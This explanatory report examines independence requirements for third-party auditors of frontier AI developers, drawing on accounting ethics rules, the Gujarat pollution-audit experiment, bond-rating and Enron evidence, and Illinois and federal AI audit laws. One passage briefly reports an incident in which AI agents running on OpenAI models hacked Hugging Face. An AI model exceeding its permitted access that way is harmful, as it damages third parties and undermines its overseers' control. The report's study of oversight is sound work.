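# Independence Requirements for Third-Party Auditors of Frontier AI Developers: Financial Ties, Fees and Conflict Certification

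## What does an outside auditor of an AI developer do, and what does independence mean?

A third-party auditor of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is an outside organisation that examines the developer's models, safeguards or conduct against a stated standard and reports its conclusion. This report concerns audits of frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these developers by how much computing power they use in training, and add revenue or spending thresholds for the heavier duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, instead defines the frontier by performance, including any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests.

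Outside auditors have a role because developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. Test results, security arrangements and internal risk assessments are largely confidential, often for good reason, and the company that holds them also wants to release its product on time. An auditor sees some of this material and publishes a conclusion, which users, insurers and governments can rely on only if they have reason to believe the auditor. Brundage and colleagues do not count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it is partly separate from the product teams.

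### Three kinds of outside assessment

In capability testing, an evaluator measures how well a model does on questions or tasks, often in fields where skill could be dangerous, such as biology or hacking. If the model scores high, the developer may add safeguards before release, such as making the model decline certain requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model in 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the work, but SecureBio reduced its scope and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

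A compliance review examines the company's conduct. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the company will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with such a document by May 2025, and noted that Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to hiring outsiders to check whether they follow theirs. The reviewer can turn each commitment into a specific control and look for evidence that it exists. For example, if a framework requires tests for bioweapons-related skill before every release, with the results going to the board, the reviewer would want dated test records and the board minutes. Interviews with staff and access to monitoring systems give stronger evidence than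 documents alone.

A company can comply fully with a weak framework, so an adequacy review judges whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks involved. The nonprofit SaferAI publishes ratings of developers' frameworks that serve this purpose, but Brundage and colleagues observe that such graders have so far worked almost entirely from public information.

Researchers define "audit" differently. Homewood and colleagues use "review" for an outsider's check of a company against a voluntary standard, often one the company has set for itself. They reserve "audit" for more formal assessments, typically of compliance with a legal duty. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for any rigorous outside assessment that uses deep access to non-public information, whether the auditor is confirming a company's claim or measuring its practices against a standard.

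Independence matters in all of this work, but some kinds leave more room for bias than others. A compliance reviewer can often check whether a record exists. Someone judging adequacy has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and there is no agreed standard for that. Capability testing is less objective than it looks, because the evaluator chooses the tasks, how thoroughly to probe the model and how to word the result.

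### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord at the White House. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord did not specify how the reviews should work. Accountants have been working out what "independent" requires for much longer. Many AI proposals resemble the ethics code published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose 2025 edition divides independence into two parts.

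Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without being swayed by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor had lost its integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism. This third party is hypothetical and need not be an accountant, but knows and understands the relevant facts and weighs them impartially. A rumour or a hostile headline is therefore not enough to show that an auditor lacks independence in appearance.

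An auditor's actual impartiality can differ from how impartial it appears. An evaluator whose lead tester is married to a developer's head of safety may judge that developer fairly, but outsiders couldn't tell. Another evaluator may have no visible tie to the company but badly want a job there. Rules can directly address only visible ties, because nobody can inspect a state of mind. For example, a ban on owning shares in the audited company can be checked, and it applies even to shareholders who would judge the company fairly.

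### The five threats to independence

IESBA sorts the circumstances that can undermine an auditor into five kinds of threat.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could influence the auditor's judgment. The clearest example in AI is stock. Many people qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one and still hold its shares, which they may be unable to sell quickly while the company is private. IESBA also counts a fee as a self-interest threat if it is so low that the auditor would struggle to do the work properly.

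Self-review is the threat that auditors will not properly judge work they did themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes outside assessors who design specialised tests for a developer or add capacity during busy periods. There is nothing wrong with such work, but if the same firm later audited the developer's risk assessment, it would be judging tests it had built.

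Advocacy means promoting a client's position to the point where objectivity suffers. One of IESBA's examples is lobbying for legislation on a client's behalf. A possible case in AI arose in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would supply its first "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Accenture already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by businesses. Under IESBA's code, one circumstance can create several threats, and this arrangement also raises a self-interest threat because it is a business interest.

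The familiarity threat is that a long or close relationship will make the auditor too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. The AI evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people in it know one another. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

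An intimidation threat exists when real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. A developer might warn an evaluator that a harsh report would mean losing early access to the next model. IESBA also gives the example of an accountant who feels pressured to agree with a client because the client has more expertise on the matter. An evaluator who has had a week with a model is in a similar position when facing engineers who have spent a year on it.

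These threats do not prove bias. Under the code, an accountant who identifies a threat must assess whether a reasonable and informed third party would consider its level acceptable. If not, the accountant can remove the circumstance that creates the threat, apply a safeguard such as a review by someone outside the team, or decline the work. For some threats no safeguard is enough, and the accountant must decline.

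### Why payment by the client is a problem among honest people

In an ordinary audit, the audited company chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it, while the people who most need a strict audit cannot hire or dismiss the auditor. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) holds that this arrangement in itself creates a self-interest threat and may also create an intimidation threat, though it notes that users of financial statements generally accept the practice.

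Wanting to keep a client can distort even an honest auditor's results. IESBA warns of unconscious as well as conscious bias, including the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief. An audit involves many small decisions: whether to spend another day on a puzzling result, whether a score just under a danger threshold is really under it, whether to report a weakness as a failure or as a suggestion for improvement. The auditor may lean slightly in the client's favor each time without noticing.

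Letting a developer choose its auditor can skew the results even if every auditor is unbiased. Suppose five auditors differ in how strict they are, and each would report exactly what it believes. A developer that can pick among them hires the most lenient one each year. The published verdict is then milder than the five would have given on average, and the stricter firms lose business. This practice, called auditor shopping, is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement as well as rules on conduct. They also point out that banning contingent fees, which depend on what the audit finds, is not sufficient. An auditor with a fixed fee may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings.

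The best argument on the other side is reputation. A favourable report is worth paying for only while outsiders trust the firm that signed it, which gives auditors a selfish reason to be strict. This incentive is real, but it depends on outsiders discovering when an audit was wrong. If a laboratory approves a faulty kettle, it will hear about the fault fairly soon. In frontier AI, much of the evidence stays confidential, and the gravest harms being assessed may never occur or may occur only once. Reputation is therefore probably a weaker check here than in product testing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which financial incentives tilted findings towards management.

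### Dependence that does not run through money

An auditor is financially dependent when it gets so much of its income from one client or funder that losing that income would threaten the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie consider small assessors especially exposed because regular contracts from a single AI company can make up much of their work. Having more clients, or being paid by someone other than the AI company, would reduce the problem.

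An evaluator also depends on the developer for access to the model, information about it and often permission to publish. This can be true even if the evaluator charges nothing. METR has reported that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products' computing power, and has acknowledged that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it incentives to stay on good terms with them. Developers take part voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues note, so an evaluator that hopes to examine a developer's next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer while assessing the current one.

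Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, describes how two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. They also conceded that a pressure unrelated to fees had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting, namely the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

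Permission to publish is still in dispute. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information, does not seek approval over a report's full text, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The companies have trade secrets to protect, but a trade secret can also be evidence that a reader needs to judge the risk.

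Changing who pays auditors would solve only part of the problem. If a government paid every auditor, the auditors would no longer depend on developers for income, but they would still need the right to see the models and report on them.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Independence rules for auditors mostly take three forms. Limits on ties bar or restrict shareholdings in the developer, management roles, recent employment and consulting work. Rules on fees forbid payment that depends on the result, cap the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client, or require fees in line with those for comparable work. Disclosure with certification requires the auditor to list its funding, holdings and past work, and to sign a statement that it meets the rules. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), includes a modest form of disclosure, signalling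 any potential conflict of interest, among an AI evaluator's minimum duties. Disclosure does not remove a conflict, but it lets readers decide how far to discount the report.

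## Does an auditor's judgment change when the audited company pays?

Independence rules make audits more expensive and exclude some of the people who know the audited company best. They are justified only if financial ties change what auditors report. Audits of frontier AI developers are too new to show whether this happens, but researchers have studied the question in accounting, bond rating and pollution control. The clearest evidence comes from a field experiment in India that randomly assigned some factories to a new system for choosing and paying auditors.

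### A field experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and files a report with the state regulator. The rules appeared strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

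Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned before starting the study reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably filing readings they had never taken.

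With the regulator's help, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, at random, to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other plants carried on hiring their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool, in this case research money, and not from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
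- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

To score accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, which put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged these scaled gaps separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. This differs from a contingent fee because auditors earned the bonus for accuracy,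 whether the plant passed or failed.

To learn how honest the audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants late in the second year, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

### What the auditors reported, and what the plants did

Auditors under the old system submitted many false readings. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney gas, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

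Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant assigned to it by lottery than at a plant that had hired it, so the improvement did not come only from better firms taking the better-paid work. Some misreporting remained. For particulates, auditors in the new system placed 39% of plants in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

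About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at those under the new system. Part of this gap came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the difference fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

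The worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up, and the regulator's records suggest this was because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the standard by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant polluted at more than ten times the standard. Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

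### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can still win business by being lenient. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they could keep the extra money or return it to the plant as a discount or bribe. If auditors are assigned by lottery but paid less than the work costs, they can't afford to do it properly.

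There are some clues about the effects of the separate parts. The pollution levels auditors reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise its timing and something else may have changed that season. They also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, where the auditors had not expected to be checked.

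The Gujarat experiment introduced central payment while also ending the plants' choice of auditor, nearly doubling the usual fee and adding a one-in-five chance of a second measurement, so it does not prove that central payment alone makes auditors honest. It does show that auditors who misreport for paying clients can report far more accurately within two years when their incentives change. It also shows that certification and mandatory rotation achieved little while the plants still hired and paid their auditors.

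### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The large American agencies used to charge investors for ratings, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years they rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

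*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in the bonds themselves should have moved both agencies' ratings, so it is a poor explanation for the convergence. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, which were those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

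The average increase in ratings was modest, at about 20% of a rating category, according to a 2011 summary by Jiang, Stanford and Xie of the research, which covered bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. This lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

Ratings can rise without becoming less reliable. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches but compares ratings with what later happened to the companies. Agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings went with higher future profits. The paper attributes this to the additional confidential information an agency gets under a contract with the issuer. This is a serious objection, because defaults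 are a more direct test of quality than a gap between two agencies' ratings. The 1970s evidence shows fairly clearly that ratings rose when issuers paid, but much less clearly that they became less reliable.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer history at a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Better information about long-standing clients cannot easily explain their higher ratings, because clients that deserved those ratings should have defaulted less often. The ratings advantage was larger among companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to press for a higher rating, and investors demanded a discount on their bonds.

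### Ratings shopping and the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold large quantities of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into tranches, the safest of which is paid first. Banks wanted as much as possible of each CDO to carry the top rating, AAA. A bank that disliked a rating agency's preliminary rating could pay a small fee to end the contract, keep the rating secret and hire another agency.

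Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, distinguished two ways ratings might have become inflated. In pure shopping, the agencies keep to their standards and the bank publishes only the ratings it likes. In catering, the agencies relax their standards to win the business. A test can distinguish the two because, if agencies keep to their standards, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than a tranche rated AAA by only one of them.

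Among 2,790 CDOs, the researchers found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They then examined 716 deals for which they had both agencies' modelling assumptions. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default for the same assets differed by 30% on average, yet they nearly always awarded the same AAA rating. They did this by making adjustments outside their models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more of a deal to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P raised the AAA share about 7% above its own model's result. Moody's also moved towards S&P, by about 3.5% in the comparable case.

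Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades. If the agencies had good reasons for the adjustments, such as information that their models left out, the adjusted deals should have performed well. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal while he ran his team. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted.

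Ratings shopping probably played a part too. Griffin and colleagues cite Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found that asset-backed securities with a single rating were downgraded more often, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse ratings. The two practices also reinforce each other, since an agency has a reason to cater only when its client can shop.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends letting issuers pay for their ratings. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the crisis, lower-rated tranches defaulted more often over ten years than higher-rated ones. This evidence is useful, but agencies can rank products correctly and still rate all of them too generously, which matters to an investor who buys only AAA bonds.

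Charging investors has its own problems, because a new payer may want something different from the auditor. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Generous ratings suit investors who want high returns but must hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

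Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not survive the scandal. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, according to Shortform's *Arthur Andersen*. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that $27 million was for consulting, which leaves about $25 million for the audit. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal audit work, so it was partly checking its own work. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) faulted the company's board for allowing this.

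Enron's balance between audit and consulting was not unusual. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites figures showing that services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits by 1999. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed to ban auditors from providing several of these services to their audit clients. After heavy lobbying by the firms, it settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid.

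Andersen's Professional Standards Group was responsible for holding the firm's own auditors to account. The group objected to the handling of Enron, and senior management overruled it. A single case can't prove that fees were the reason, though they are an obvious explanation. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times soon after Enron's collapse that there was not yet enough information to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgment. Andersen had also audited Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Failures at more than one client are more worrying than one bad audit, but they could reflect a weak firm rather than the influence of fees.

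### Bias that auditors do not notice

Most of the dishonesty in Gujarat must have been deliberate, because it involved inventing pollution readings. Psychologists who study auditors are more concerned with bias in auditors who believe they are being fair. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

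No money depended on the auditors' answers, and none of them expected to meet the client. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen. Still, the effect was modest and the exercise was hypothetical. When the researchers asked the same auditors what the correct accounting would be, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

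In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people, most of them young and none of them professional auditors, to play the buyer and seller of a fictional company and the agents who advised them. Each agent gave a public report and then a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if the private estimate came close to an expert panel's. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

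How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains and some the prospect of future business, and all three groups gave estimates that favoured their own side. Buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their estimates by only about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee and the bias remained. The agents had acted as advocates before they acted as judges, which creates more pressure towards bias than most auditors face, and each role had only a few dozen people. Still, the results are evidence against the view that a flat fee makes an auditor neutral.

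Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe how small biases might grow over several audits. In the first year, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the third year the practice clearly breaks the rules, and by the fourth the auditor is helping to hide it. They offer this as a hypothesis about cases like Enron, not as something they observed there. It is the main reason they favour making companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule.

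Disclosing the conflict may not help much. Decision Science News describes work by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who found that disclosure can even increase bias, because advisers may then feel morally free to give slanted advice.

### Evidence that fees do not corrupt auditors

The studies of real financial audits are much less one-sided. Many use going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a company may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor afraid of losing income should issue fewer of them. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between an auditor's readiness to issue a going-concern opinion and its non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held up under several alternative methods.

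Other researchers have reached different conclusions. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer going-concern warnings to distressed clients. The fees may have made the auditors more lenient, or consulting may have taught them enough about their clients to avoid needless warnings, as the profession has long argued. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues are convinced that conflicts of interest bias auditors, but they cite three studies suggesting that high consulting fees had this effect and six that dispute it.

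These results should lower confidence that consulting work routinely corrupts audits, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of being paid by the client. Every company in these studies pays its own auditor, so researchers can compare large fees with small ones but can't compare these auditors with auditors paid by someone else. Going-concern opinions are also unusually visible, because an auditor who gives no warning before a company fails can expect awkward questions and perhaps a lawsuit. An auditor could be strict about these opinions and still give way on smaller matters that nobody will check.

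DeFond and colleagues' result fits the view that reputation and legal liability keep auditors honest. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation or a large damages award to please one of them. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues accept that the firms have this interest but doubt that it is strong enough. A lawsuit is uncertain and years away, while an angry client is an immediate problem. The partner in charge of an account may also have more to lose from a client's departure than the firm does. In 1995 Congress weakened the threat of lawsuits by reducing the share of damages an accounting firm could be made to pay. Andersen's fate partly supports both sides. The market and the courts punished the firm about as severely as a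 firm can be punished, but the prospect of punishment had not stopped it from approving Enron's accounts.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Rating CDOs is probably the closest of these cases to auditing AI, because the rating agencies were assessing complicated new products with little history, and each could defend quite different assumptions. Bankers could pass on one agency's preliminary view to its competitor, and an AI developer could similarly tell one evaluator that another takes a more relaxed view of the same test result.

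Back-checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. A second evaluator could rerun a capability test if the developer kept the same model version available and gave both teams similar access. It could also recheck the records behind a compliance review. But no instrument measures whether a safety framework is good enough. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second opinion on that question, they might learn to predict that opinion instead of forming their own.

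Gujarat's regulator also had hundreds of plants to assign among several dozen audit firms, so losing one plant rarely threatened a firm. In contrast, only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one contract can be a large part of an evaluator's income. Randomly reassigning auditors every year would also waste much of what they learn about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's business. Proposals for random assignment or central payment in AI have to account for both problems.

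A developer may also share less with an auditor it did not choose. If the 2014 study of bond ratings is right, a paying client gives the auditor better information. In that case, changing who pays could make the auditor more independent but less informed, unless the auditor also has a legal right of access.

An honest report might not change what a developer does, either. The plants that cleaned up in Gujarat were those whose electricity the regulator might otherwise have cut off. An unfavorable audit with no penalty would still inform the public, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to do more.

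AI evaluators seem less likely to invent results than auditors in Gujarat were, partly because many evaluators are nonprofits whose staff care about the risks they test for. Unnoticed bias, like that found in the laboratory experiments, is a more plausible danger. In those experiments, agents on a fixed fee still tended to favour whoever had hired them, so banning contingent fees would probably leave much of that bias in place.

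## Which laws and proposals call for independent auditors of frontier developers?

Illinois is so far the only American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement begins in 2028. A stricter bill is pending in Congress, California has set up a voluntary system, and the European Union expects outside testing of the riskiest models. Six large technology companies have also promised the White House to use outside auditors, but no federal law requires them to do so.

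### Audit duties that fell away

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2026, to check their compliance with the bill's safety rules. The requirement applied to developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. In New York, an early version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required a yearly outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025.

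SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, lost its audit clause too. An early version would have required large developers to hire an auditor each year and give it any records it reasonably needed, with the results going to the state Attorney General, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The version Newsom signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but not to have an outsider check whether they follow it. California bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care also lost their audit clauses.

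Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, explained some of their resistance in a letter about AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal liability for misconduct, and they called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. The lack of rules is probably only part of the explanation, since trade associations also opposed SB 813, which was meant to supply them.

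### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Unlike those bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Amendments had made it easier to accept. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. They also delayed the bill from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that it gives private citizens no right to sue.

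Illinois's audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York use similar thresholds, so the three laws cover largely the same companies.

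An Illinois audit is a compliance review. Each covered developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles ten matters, including the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the risks of models it uses internally, and the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, which it sets itself. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and related duties, such as publishing reports on new models, and explains any material deviations. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework.

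Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for accounting but not yet for AI audits, so the first AI auditors will have considerable freedom to decide how much evidence is enough. The developer must give auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

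Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send copies to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may first redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the Illinois act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

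Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties in court. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's bill also penalizes a developer that breaks its own framework, so an auditor's findings could lead to a fine. These amounts are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

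### The FRONTIER Act: two tiers of examination

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues on 23 July. It grew out of a discussion draft that would have made all large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill requires licensed auditors only for the largest companies.

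Both tiers apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because the bill counts spending, it would cover a heavily funded company with few sales, which the Illinois revenue test would miss. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The rules could therefore miss equally dangerous models if better algorithms let developers build them with less computing power.

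Large developers would hire a third party every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. The audit clause closely matches the one in Illinois, but the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder to pass an audit with a weak framework. The audits would start a year after enactment.

Very large developers would need both the yearly audit and continuing assessment by a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would review whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. An IVO would have a great deal of discretion in weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic.

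The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether those fixes are enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

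In Gujarat, honest audits changed behaviour mainly at the plants that faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would back an IVO's findings with a similar threat, since the government could stop a product because of them. It would also give developers a much stronger motive to look for a lenient IVO.

A developer that skipped an audit or assessment, or withheld access from its IVO, would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Disobeying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

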